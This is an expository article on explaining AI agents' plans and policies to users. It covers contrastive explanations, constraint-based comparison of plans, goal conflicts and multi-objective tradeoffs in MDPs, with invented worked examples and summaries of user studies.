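# Explaining the Plans and Policies of AI Agents to Their Users

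## What explaining a plan or policy involves

Explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning are two fields of artificial intelligence research that address the same practical problem. A machine acts over many steps, and its user wants to know why it did one thing and not another. For example, an office robot has to reach a desk, and the shortest route runs through a narrow gap between two walls. The robot drives round the room instead, and its user asks why it did not go straight. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates nearly the same situation on a grid. The robot there has a protruding arm that might hit the wall on the direct route, and an onlooker who has not thought about the arm would not guess the reason for the detour.

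### Plans, policies and the models behind them

The detour is a plan: a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A planner, the program that searches for such sequences, works from a model of the task. In a symbolic model, the kind that researchers write in the planning language PDDL, the task consists of named facts and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. One action on the robot's direct route might look like this:

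- Action: go-through-gap
- Preconditions: at-door, arm-folded
- Effects: at-desk becomes true, at-door becomes false
- Cost: 2

Sreedharan and colleagues treat a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action is available in state *s* if its preconditions are a subset of *s*. Taking the action removes the facts it makes false from *s* and adds the facts it makes true, which gives the state (*s* \ deletes) ∪ adds. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

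Some invented numbers illustrate the puzzle. Suppose the robot starts at the door with its arm out. Folding the arm costs 4, taking the gap costs 2, and driving round the room costs 5. The robot must fold its arm before taking the gap, so the direct route costs 6 and the detour is optimal. A user who does not know about the precondition arm-folded thinks the direct route costs 2, so the detour seems to cost 3 more than necessary.

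A fixed list of actions is enough as long as every action does what the model predicts. When outcomes are uncertain, the robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it may be in. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy from experience in such an environment and tries to maximise its expected return, the total reward it can expect to collect over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard measure of a single choice, *Q*^π(*s*, *a*), which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on.

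Now suppose the robot can try the gap with its arm out. Nine times in ten it gets through at a cost of 2. One time in ten it jams, and recovery adds 40 to that cost. The expected cost of going straight is 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6, so the detour, at 5, is again the better choice.

Most learned policies are neural networks, which nobody can read the way a user could read a short set of rules. Researchers therefore produce post-hoc explanations, which come after the decision and apply to systems that their designers did not build to be readable. Saulières also distinguishes local explanations, which cover one choice of action, from global ones, which describe the whole policy.

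The right explanation also depends on who is asking. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes the end user from the person who wrote the model and the person who wrote the search algorithm. The algorithm's designer may want a picture of the search tree, but the end user mostly wants to know which features of the task make the plan a good one. That answer holds for any algorithm that could have found the plan.

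Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A proof that the detour is optimal is strictly a justification. The difference is small for a planner that actually optimises its route, but it can be large for a neural network that happened to learn the detour.

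### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

Much work on explainable AI deals with classification. For example, when a network labels a photograph, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the photograph that most influenced the label. All the input the network used is in that one photograph.

The same technique can be applied to the robot's camera image from the moment it turned away from the gap, and it may highlight the gap. But the jam that the robot avoided is not in the image, because it never happened. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues more generally that methods for classifiers transfer easily to a single choice of action, but the causes of an agent's decision can lie in its past or its future. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) also attributes the difference to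 time, since an explanation of an action has to cover the action's effects, which may be delayed.

Explaining a plan also involves the alternative that the user has in mind, which researchers call the foil. An answer to "why this rather than that?" is a contrastive explanation. In classification the foil is another label, but in planning it is a whole course of action, and the user has usually named only part of it. A user who asks why a robot didn't go straight, for example, may not say whether it would have folded its arm first or what it would have done if it had jammed. Chakraborti and colleagues call such a question a partial foil, which stands for every plan that contains the action the user mentioned. On their account, a good answer lets the user verify that the planner could not have produced the foil, or that the foil is no better than the plan.

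For a policy, the foil (the user's alternative) has to cover every state that might follow. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) handles this by comparing the expected consequences of the agent's behaviour with those of the foil. It first translates states and actions into more descriptive terms.

Pointing works well enough for photographs but is clumsy for events that unfold over time. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of explaining why you took an earlier flight than a friend expected. If you could only point, you would have to point at stretches of a shared "video history". A sentence would be enough, provided it used words you both understand.

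### Four reasons for a user's puzzlement

*Goal Alignment* (2023) lists three mismatches between user and agent that leave the user confused: in knowledge of the task, in ability to reason about it, and in vocabulary. How the agent weighs its goals would fall under knowledge of the task, but it should be treated as a fourth mismatch because explaining it calls for a different sort of answer.

The user may not have worked out how the alternative would turn out. Someone can know all about the arm and still not realise that folding it and going through the gap is less efficient than driving round. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) notes that people have limited reasoning ability, so a person and an agent with the same model of the task may still reach different decisions. In that case, the agent should work out the alternative and show the user the result.

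The user may instead understand both outcomes but not know how the agent weighs its goals. For example, the detour might take forty seconds longer but avoid damaging the paintwork. Another simulation will not help, because the user needs to know how much delay the robot accepts for a given reduction in risk, and may well disagree with that tradeoff. Sreedharan and colleagues expect a gap to remain between people's true preferences and a system's estimate of them, and they see dialogue about decisions as a chance for the user to correct that estimate.

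A third possibility is that the user has no words for what the agent represents. A neural network policy that takes in pixels may contain nothing that corresponds to "gap" or "arm". Even an accurate account of computation over such an inscrutable representation would not help the user. Some systems therefore link the agent's states to concepts that the user has named.

Finally, the user may hold false beliefs about the task, for instance that the arm is always folded. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes how an agent can reach a result its user did not expect when it reasons partly from facts the user does not accept. A surprising result is not necessarily a mistake, since, as Sreedharan and colleagues observe, we are also surprised when a toddler makes an optimal chess move. Model reconciliation means correcting the user's mental model of the task until the plan looks optimal in that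 model.

One system may address several of these at once. For example, a robot that says "My arm is out, and folding it to go through the gap would take more effort than going round" corrects the user's belief about its arm and explains how the alternative would turn out. An explanation can fail if the system misdiagnoses why the user disagrees with the plan. A user who is sure that the arm is folded has no reason to accept a simulation in which it hits the wall.

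### Contrastive, selective and social

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concludes that good explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Each of these properties implies a specific requirement for an algorithm.

A contrastive explanation depends on the foil, which is the alternative the user has in mind. In Miller's example, a woman called Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" satisfies someone who expected the door to stay closed, but it doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. An algorithm therefore has to get the foil from the user or infer it, and then output the difference between the two cases. Miller complains that most systems that take contrastive questions don't output this difference.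 Giving two complete explanations side by side leaves the comparison to the user.

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every why-question has a foil. In their view, someone who asks out of plain curiosity wants an unbroken causal chain instead of a contrast. The robot's user, however, expected a straight line and got something else, and the contrastive reading seems safe for that sort of question.

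Explanations are selective, meaning that people pick one or two causes out of a great many. An algorithm needs a rule for what to leave out, and the obvious rule, keeping the explanation as small as possible, is not enough. Chakraborti and colleagues cite work in which users valued corrections differently even though the theory treats them as equivalent.

An explanation is social when the explainer fits it to what they believe the other person believes. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. For an algorithm, this is probably the hardest of the three demands to meet, because it requires some representation of the user, which a planner doesn't need to find an optimal plan.

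Miller also finds that citing causes works better on people than citing probabilities. "The arm can catch on the wall" is therefore a better answer than "there is a one in ten chance of a jam". But the robot's choice in a Markov decision process depends on that probability, which the causal answer leaves out. If the chance of a jam were one in twenty, the expected cost of the gap would fall to 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4, and the robot should go straight, even though the arm could still catch.

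All of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller argues that it carries over to artificial agents, partly because people attribute human-like traits to these agents and will expect the same kind of explanation from them. This is plausible but should be tested on users.

### What user studies measure

Researchers can evaluate an explanation without users by measuring its fidelity, or how accurately it describes the system. Sreedharan and colleagues give a simple check, which they call soundness. If a bank's system gives lack of collateral as the reason for refusing a loan, the decision should change when the applicant provides collateral.

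Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers in their field overwhelmingly prefer measures of fidelity and performance, and that those who do test explanations on people commonly ask for opinions. But an explanation can be faithful and still mean nothing to the person reading it. User studies measure several different things, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

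| Measure | What the participant does | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Rates explanations or picks a favourite | Whether the participant learned anything |
| Self-reported understanding | Rates their own grasp of the agent | Whether that rating is right |
| Prediction of behaviour | Names the agent's next action or its goal | Whether the participant knows the reason for it |
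| Correct judgement of a decision | Says whether a plan was optimal, or whether the agent erred | Whether the judgement carries over to new cases |
| Success at the task | Solves a problem, alone or with the agent | Whether the explanation made the difference |

The last row is why Gyevnar and Towers want every study to include a group that gets no explanation. Testing prediction also has a drawback, because if participants must name the next action, the explanation cannot mention that action, even where mentioning it would be natural.

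Preference is the easiest of the five to over-interpret. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which users tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action. This is useful to designers, but it does not show that the users understood the policy any better.

An experiment by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, shows how widely opinion and performance can differ. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants then had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants reached 53.0% with a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training, 34.9%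 with a description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence naming its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

Participants rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 out of 5 and of the video at 3.56, though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The description of rewards got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the saliency map and the sentence, which were designed to explain the next action and not a long-term goal. The study also had no group without explanations, and some participants said the task confused them. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone could have identified the useful explanations from the ratings alone.

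Users can even like an explanation that is polite and true but has no content, such as a robot's statement, "I took the route that gets me to the desk most efficiently." Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested such explanations, which they call placebic, on 189 people who had to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice cases, one group read sentences such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A second group read reasons they could apply to other cases, such as that a person who will live long benefits from filing later because the monthly payments are higher. A third group read no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

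People given real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Readers learned nothing measurable from the empty explanations. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

The evidence for equal satisfaction was only just statistically significant, however (p = 0.048). Participants given the real reasons earned more bonus money than those given no explanation, but their errors were not significantly smaller. The task also involved a single piece of advice about a pension, which is much simpler than an agent's behaviour over many steps.

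## A planner that computes the user's alternative and compares it

When users ask why an agent didn't do something else, one answer is to plan that alternative and show them the result. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this with an ordinary planner. The system turns the user's question into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user sees the new plan next to the old one. The user can then question either plan and add further constraints.

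The system does not record or try to infer what the user believes. It assumes only that the user and the planner share names for actions, facts and objects, so that a question about "the lift" refers to something in the planner's model.

### What people ask about a plan

To find out which questions the system would have to handle, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people online and showed them animations of three planning problems: a family crossing a river, packages travelling by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them. Of the 168 questions, 151 contrasted a decision in the plan with an alternative, and these fall into seven types.

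| Question | Times asked | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include A? | 75 | Forbid A |
| Why does the plan use A at this point and not B? | 35 | Do B at this point, then replan |
| Why does the plan leave out A? | 17 | Require A |
| Why does A come before B and not after it? | 10 | Allow A only after B |
| Why does A happen outside this time window? | 6 | Allow A only inside the window |
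| Why does A happen now and not so much earlier or later? | 6 | Require A, and only at the shifted time |
| Why doesn't A happen in this time window? | 2 | Require A at least once in the window |

For two of the three videos, the instructions limited participants to questions about the plan's decisions or actions, which must have raised the share of contrastive questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the unrestricted video also began with "why". All the participants had read a detailed description of each task, and people who know less might well start by asking "what is that robot doing?"

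### How a question becomes a constraint

Let Π be the planning problem and φ a condition on plans, such as "the plan includes the lift". Every plan for the restricted problem, which Krarup and colleagues write as Π × φ, must also solve Π and satisfy φ. PDDL has no direct way to require or forbid an action, so they add a fact that records whether the action has happened.

Take an invented example. A delivery robot has to bring a parcel from the ground floor to an office upstairs, and it has five actions:

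| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | downstairs, parcel downstairs | parcel on board | 1 |
| fetch-card | downstairs | has card | 3 |
| take-ramp | downstairs | upstairs | 5 |
| take-lift | downstairs, has card | upstairs | 4 |
| unload | upstairs, parcel on board | parcel delivered | 1 |

The lowest-cost plan is load, take-ramp, unload, with a cost of 7. The user knows that the lift is quicker than the ramp and asks why the robot didn't take it. The system adds a fact, lift-used, which is false at the start. It gives take-lift the extra effect of making lift-used true, and it changes the goal from "parcel delivered" to "parcel delivered and lift-used". Any plan that reaches this goal has to include take-lift. The planner needs no changes, and it returns fetch-card, load, take-lift, unload, with a cost of 9. The user's alternative is valid, but its cost is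 2 higher than the original plan's.

Forbidding an action works the other way round. If the user asks why the robot took the ramp, the system adds a fact, ramp-unused, which is true at the start and is also part of the goal. The action take-ramp makes it false and no action makes it true again, so no valid plan can include the ramp. In this building the planner would return the lift plan again, because the lift is the only other way up.

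Krarup and colleagues illustrate the method with a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets to prepared shelves in 20.003 minutes. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet even though he passes right by it. When the system requires that action, the best plan takes 23.502 minutes.

The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way that misses the point of the question. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner has him set it up but nobody uses it, and the plan takes 23.004 minutes. The user presumably wanted to know whether shelf 4 could be useful. A stricter version of the constraint requires a chain of effects from the user's action to one of the goals. With that version, the plan takes 29.003 minutes, and Tom puts a pallet on shelf 4 and then picks it up again.

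This comparison doesn't prove that the original plan was the best one, because planners for tasks with durations and quantities often return a good plan rather than the best. In tests on standard planning problems with randomly generated questions, some constraints led to better plans than the original, including one that cut a plan's duration from 256 to 171. A sceptical user may therefore be right, and Krarup and colleagues describe the process as a negotiation that can end with either side's plan.

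### When the alternative is impossible

Suppose someone has lost the key card, so fetch-card is no longer available. The user asks about the lift again, and the system builds the same restricted problem. The robot can reach only five states: downstairs without the parcel, downstairs with it, upstairs without it, upstairs with it, and upstairs with the parcel delivered. The fact lift-used is false in all five, so the restricted problem has no plan.

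The user learns that the robot can't deliver the parcel by lift, according to its own model, but not that the card is the obstacle. The result would also be "no plan found" if the lift had broken down or the parcel were too wide for its doors, and the user might do something different in each case.

The answer also depends on exactly what the user asked. At one point in the warehouse plan, Tom prepares a shelf, and a user might ask why he doesn't load the second pallet instead. For this type of question, the system keeps the plan up to that point, carries out the user's action and replans from the resulting state. The task is then impossible, because both robots are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. But in the 23.502-minute plan Tom loads the same pallet after preparing the shelves, so a user would be wrong to conclude that he can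 never carry it.

A planner may also stop before it has ruled out every plan. In the tests with random questions, the planner found no solution within the time limit for 86 of 840 restricted problems, and Krarup and colleagues could not say whether these had solutions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems in which some quantities, such as a car's speed, change continuously. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether a plan exists, so Sarwar uses a separate method, bounded reachability analysis, to try to prove that there is none. Without such a proof, a planner should report only that it found no plan, not that the user's alternative is impossible.

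Other researchers have tried to supply the missing reason. Chakraborti and colleagues describe "excuses", which are changes to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. For the lift, an excuse would be "I could do it if I had the card." *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) explains the failure by finding a subgoal that the agent can't reach. Its method simplifies the model until the task becomes solvable, extracts the facts that every plan in the simplified model must make true, and looks for one that can't be achieved in the more detailed model. For the lift, that fact would be "has card". Sarwar and Ray apply a related idea to continuous systems in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025), where the explanation is a waypoint that every plan would have to pass through but the system can't reach.

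### What the users thought

Krarup and colleagues tested their interface on 20 volunteers, who imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned the plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the system useful. All 20 could ask for alternative plans. For ten of them, the interface also coloured the differences between the two plans and highlighted their costs. The other ten saw the plans side by side without these aids.

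The group with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24.2 minutes with the system, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes in the other group. Participants then rated the explanations on a five-point satisfaction scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without (p ≈ 10⁻⁷ for the difference). That p-value is surprisingly small for 20 people. The test seems to have pooled every rating from every participant. If so, it overstates the evidence, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

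The study gave both groups the alternative plans, so it tested the value of highlighting rather than of computing the alternative. It measured satisfaction, not whether participants could predict what the robots would do or spot a bad plan.

The written comments may be more informative than the ratings. Participants liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but several wanted explanations the system didn't provide. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another wanted to see the logic behind each decision.

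### Showing that a plan is worse without saying why

These participants had noticed the method's main weakness, which is that users see a worse plan and have to work out for themselves why it is worse. In the warehouse, for instance, Tom prepares both shelves and then drives to shelf 2, where he has nothing to do, and a user asks why. The plan without that trip is worse, taking 23.502 minutes, because Tom would be standing at shelf 1, where Jerry has to deliver a pallet. Krarup and colleagues explain this to their readers, but their system displays only the two timed lists of actions, and users need some patience to find where Tom blocks Jerry.

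Sometimes the comparison is enough, since anyone who sees fetch-card in the lift plan can guess what went wrong. For longer plans, a program could build a better explanation from information already in the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues describe an older technique that explains an action by tracing its causal links, the later preconditions it makes true, through to the goal. Tom's trip makes shelf 1 unoccupied, Jerry can drive there only if it is unoccupied, and delivering the pallet there is a goal. A program could turn that chain into "Tom moves on so that Jerry can reach shelf 1." For the lift, it could report that the ride lowers the plan's total cost by 1 compared with the ramp, but the card it requires adds 3. Krarup and colleagues suggest using causal structure in this way but leave it to future work.

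Another approach states the reason in a short clause and leaves out the alternative plan. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) does this for a robot that crosses a grid map by following a policy for a Markov decision process. Its explanations draw on three quantities: selectiveness, responsibility and constrictiveness.

Selectiveness determines which decisions to explain. For each action *a* in a state *s*, the program computes ω(*s*, *a*), the expected value of the next state, which in this case is the expected remaining distance. A state is critical if the gap between its best and worst actions exceeds a threshold. In one square of the map, the robot can go east or south. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The expected distance to the destination is 5.56 from the square to the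 east, 10.00 from the one to the south, and 6.67 from the current square. This gives

ω(east) = 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 6.67 ≈ 5.67

ω(south) = 0.9 × 10.00 + 0.1 × 6.67 ≈ 9.67

The gap is 4, and with the threshold set to 0 the square counts as critical.

Responsibility is the difference between an action's ω and the lowest ω available in that state, so it is 4 for south and 0 for east. This difference supports the explanation "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." Constrictiveness measures how far an action limits later choices. The program counts the actions available at the critical states still ahead and gets four after going east and two after going south. It can then add that east leads to "the most flexible future route".

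Chen and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw three maps with seven versions of the explanation, including no explanation, and rated their own understanding and their trust that the information was correct. Adding a reason to a single move, about either the shortest route or flexibility, raised ratings of understanding, but only the reason about the shortest route clearly raised trust. In the preference questions, 46% chose the explanation with the shortest-route reason and 38% chose the move stated without a reason. For the flexibility reason, 48% chose the explanation and 32% chose the move alone.

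Selectiveness did worse. People needed less time to read explanations that covered only the critical moves, but they reported less understanding and less trust than with a full list of moves, and they preferred the full list by 57.7% to 26.3%. The researchers had expected that combining all three features would raise understanding, but it did not. Miller found that people give selective explanations, but that evidently doesn't mean they like receiving them, at least on a ten-by-ten map where the full list is only a few sentences long.

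The results partly support the objection, because people rated a decision more highly when it came with a reason. But the ratings don't measure whether participants could have used that reason to judge another route. "Because it leads to the shortest route" also resembles the empty explanations that Shymanski and colleagues tested, which satisfied people without teaching them anything.

### Goals that cannot be met together

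The alternative plan may also be worse because it gives up something the user cares about. Comparing two plans shows what one alternative gives up, but the user may want to know whether every alternative would give it up. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a tool that answers this question, using a framework that Eifler and other colleagues had published the same year.

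The user first lists plan properties, each of which is true or false of any plan. A property can be an ordinary goal, such as delivering a certain package, or a condition on the whole plan, such as using the same truck for two packages. One property entails another if every plan that has the first also has the second. The tool focuses on exclusions, where achieving one set of properties means giving up at least one member of another set. This happens exactly when no plan within the budget achieves both sets, so the tool only has to find the combinations that no plan can achieve.

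It keeps the smallest ones. A minimal unsolvable goal subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves whatever is left when any one of them is removed. Suppose a robot has 8 units of charge and three deliveries to make. The one to the lab costs 3 units, the one to the office 4 and the one to the store 6, and the costs simply add up. A simple way to find the conflicts is to start with the smallest sets:

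- Each delivery is possible alone.
- Lab and office together cost 7, which is possible.
- Lab and store cost 9, which is a conflict.
- Office and store cost 10, which is another conflict.
- All three cost 13, but this set already contains a smaller conflict, so it is not minimal.

If the robot has served the lab and the office and the user asks why it skipped the store, the answer is that going to the store would have ruled out the lab and would also have ruled out the office. No single alternative plan could show this, because the claim is about every plan the robot could have made. Finding these conflicts can take a lot of computation. Eifler and Hoffmann's example has eleven properties and therefore 2,048 possible subsets, although a program can skip many of them because any subset that contains a known conflict is also impossible. For user studies, their tool computes all the conflicts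 in advance.

In that example, two trucks, each with three units of fuel, deliver five packages around a small town, and there are ten minimal conflicts. A user who asks why the plan doesn't avoid the road between the café and the packing station learns that avoiding it would mean using different trucks for two of the packages. This answer gives a reason in terms of goals, which is often what a user needs to choose between them, but it doesn't identify the cause of the conflict, in this case the shortage of fuel. The tool also can't account for preferences that aren't on the list.

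In a small study, Eifler and Hoffmann compared using the tool with and without explanations. They assigned points to each property to give participants a goal. They acknowledge that this contradicts their premise that users' preferences are too hard to express as a score. They call the outcome encouraging, but the participants were six planning researchers from their own group who already knew the framework, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary users.

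### A language model between the user and the planner

All these systems require the user to pick a question from a menu or properties from a list. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) puts language models between the user and the planner so that people can ask questions in their own words. One model translates the question into a formal question type with arguments, a planning program computes the conflicts, and another model puts the answer into a sentence.

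Their example is a parent's afternoon with three goals: shopping, cooking dinner, and taking the children to a match. Only dinner and the match conflict, because both take place in the evening. Suppose the current plan includes the match and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The language model translates this into a "how" question about the cooking goal. The explanation program returns the match as the goal to drop, and the parent reads, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

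The program uses the conflicts to find remedies. To make the remaining goals achievable, the user has to drop at least one goal from every conflict. A set of dropped goals that does this without including any goal unnecessarily is called a minimal correction set. In the example with the robot's three deliveries, the user can give up either the store delivery or both the lab and office deliveries.

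Fouilhé and colleagues leave the planning to a dedicated program because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. That judgement may not hold for long, but using a separate planner also has the advantage that the explanation comes from the same model of the task as the plan. The translation remains a weak point, because if the language model mistranslates the question, the user gets a correct answer to a different question and may not notice.

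Letting users ask questions in their own words also helped less than one might expect. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. The researchers therefore added a language model that suggests questions suited to the current plan.

In their main study, lay participants worked on a planning task with either the language-model interface or one that used fixed templates. The researchers assessed both how people perceived the system and how well it helped them with the task, a more demanding test than a satisfaction scale alone. Since both interfaces give explanations, we can't tell from this comparison how much better people plan when they know about the conflicts.

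## A delivery robot that explains its tradeoffs

Some tradeoffs are a matter of degree, unlike the parent's choice between cooking dinner and getting to the match. A robot that delivers parcels in an office building can save a minute by accepting a somewhat higher risk of bumping into things, and its user may want to know how much risk it accepts per minute saved. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a planner that compares its policy with alternatives that do better on one objective and worse on another. The planner looks for these alternatives itself, whereas the user of Krarup and colleagues' system had to suggest each one.

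The robot has to reach its destination quickly, without collisions and without intruding on people in private areas. It can drive at full or half speed. At full speed it may hit obstacles, and the risk depends on how densely they are packed. In an example from *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), the robot plans a route that takes 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. It tells the user that a more direct route would take 4 minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and a lot of intrusion, and that the time saved isn't worth it.

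### Putting the costs into words

The robot follows a policy for a Markov decision process. For each objective, the designer writes a function QAᵢ(*s*, *a*), which gives the expected amount of quality *i* (seconds, collisions, intrusion) that the robot incurs by taking action *a* in state *s*. The planner then minimises a weighted sum:

*C*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ QAᵢ(*s*, *a*)

Each weight *k*ᵢ is positive and works as the price of one unit of that quality. A single total cost would mean little to a user, so the program also adds up each quality separately along the policy π:

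*J*ᵢ^π(*s*) = QAᵢ(*s*, π(*s*)) + Σ_{s′} *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *J*ᵢ^π(*s*′)

The expected total from state *s* onwards is the amount from the next action plus the expected total from wherever that action leads. For example, if a route has two cluttered stretches with a 0.2 chance of a collision on each, the expected number of collisions is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The chance of at least one collision is 36%, not 40%, because the robot gets through both stretches safely 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

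The expected cost of the whole policy is Σᵢ *k*ᵢ *J*ᵢ. For the two routes in Garlan's example, we can invent prices of $1 per second, $200 per collision and $10 per point of intrusion. We can also assume that the planned route scores 2 points for intrusion and the direct route scores 6.

- Planned route: 300 + 0.2 × 200 + 2 × 10 = $360
- Direct route: 240 + 0.4 × 200 + 6 × 10 = $380

The robot is right to take the longer route at these prices. For a user who doesn't care about intrusion, though, it has chosen the wrong route, because without the intrusion term the longer route costs $340 and the shorter one costs $320.

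The "2 points" in this example show why the program can't report every quality in the same way. Everyone knows what 300 seconds are, but an intrusion score is an arbitrary scale that the designer made up. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of quality:

| Kind of quality | Example | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | "the expected number of collisions is 0.8" |
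| Standard measurement | Travel time | "the expected travel time is 10 minutes" |
| Graded events | Intrusiveness | The robot will be non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 |

For graded events, the program counts how often the policy incurs each grade and leaves out the score. This requires the designer to label each location as public, semi-private or private, and each move with its distance and obstacle density.

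### Finding alternatives worth mentioning

Most of the possible routes through a building are bad in every respect, so the program considers only Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved on one quality without getting worse on another. For each quality *i*, it looks for a Pareto-optimal policy that does better on *i* than the robot's own. To do this, it sets an upper bound θᵢ on the expected total of that quality, gives the quality a small weight in the cost function, keeps the other weights the same, and solves the decision process again. For travel time, this amounts to finding the best the robot could do on collisions and intrusion if it had to arrive within four minutes.

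With three qualities, this produces at most three alternatives. If no policy can improve a quality, the robot reports that its plan already achieves the best possible value for that quality.

Trying out different weights to see which policies come up would miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose route A takes 200 seconds with 1 expected collision, B takes 320 seconds with 0.6, and C takes 400 seconds with none. All three are Pareto-optimal. If time costs $1 a second, B is cheaper than A only if a collision costs more than $300, and cheaper than C only if a collision costs less than about $133. No price satisfies both conditions, so a planner that minimises a weighted sum of time and collisions will never choose B, although one that minimises expected collisions subject to a 350-second limit will choose it.

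The bound makes the planning problem harder, because it applies to the whole journey and not to any one decision. Sukkerd and colleagues solve it with a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The main unknowns are occupation measures, written *x*(*s*, *a*), which are the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, compare these quantities to a flow through pipes. One unit enters at the starting state, whatever flows into an intermediate state must flow out again, and one unit arrives at the goal. The expected total of each quality is then a plain sum:

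*J*ᵢ = Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) QAᵢ(*s*, *a*)

Both the cost and the bound are therefore linear in *x*, which is what a standard solver needs.

With only these constraints, the solver may split the flow. If we ignore intrusion on Garlan's two routes and require an expected travel time of at most 270 seconds, the solution with the fewest expected collisions is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, which gives 270 seconds and 0.3 collisions on average. But no actual trip takes 270 seconds, and a user who asked about a faster route would be puzzled by an answer involving a coin toss. Sukkerd and colleagues use only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because these are easier to describe and because a robot making a delivery carries out its decisions only once.

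The whole-number unknowns enforce this. For every state and action there is a binary variable Δ(*s*, *a*), which is either 0 or 1, and the program adds two conditions:

- Σₐ Δ(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 in every state *s*
- *x*(*s*, *a*) / *X* ≤ Δ(*s*, *a*), where *X* is a constant at least as large as any *x*(*s*, *a*)

If an action's Δ is 0, no flow can pass through it. Since only one Δ per state can be 1, all the flow leaving a state goes through a single action, which is the policy's action for that state. In the coin example, the solver would now have to send the whole unit of flow down the direct route, with 240 seconds and 0.4 collisions.

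This formulation is adapted from Dolgov and Durfee's *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (2005), and it makes planning harder. Schmalz and Trevizan note that efficient algorithms can find the best randomised policy under such constraints, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every large problem.

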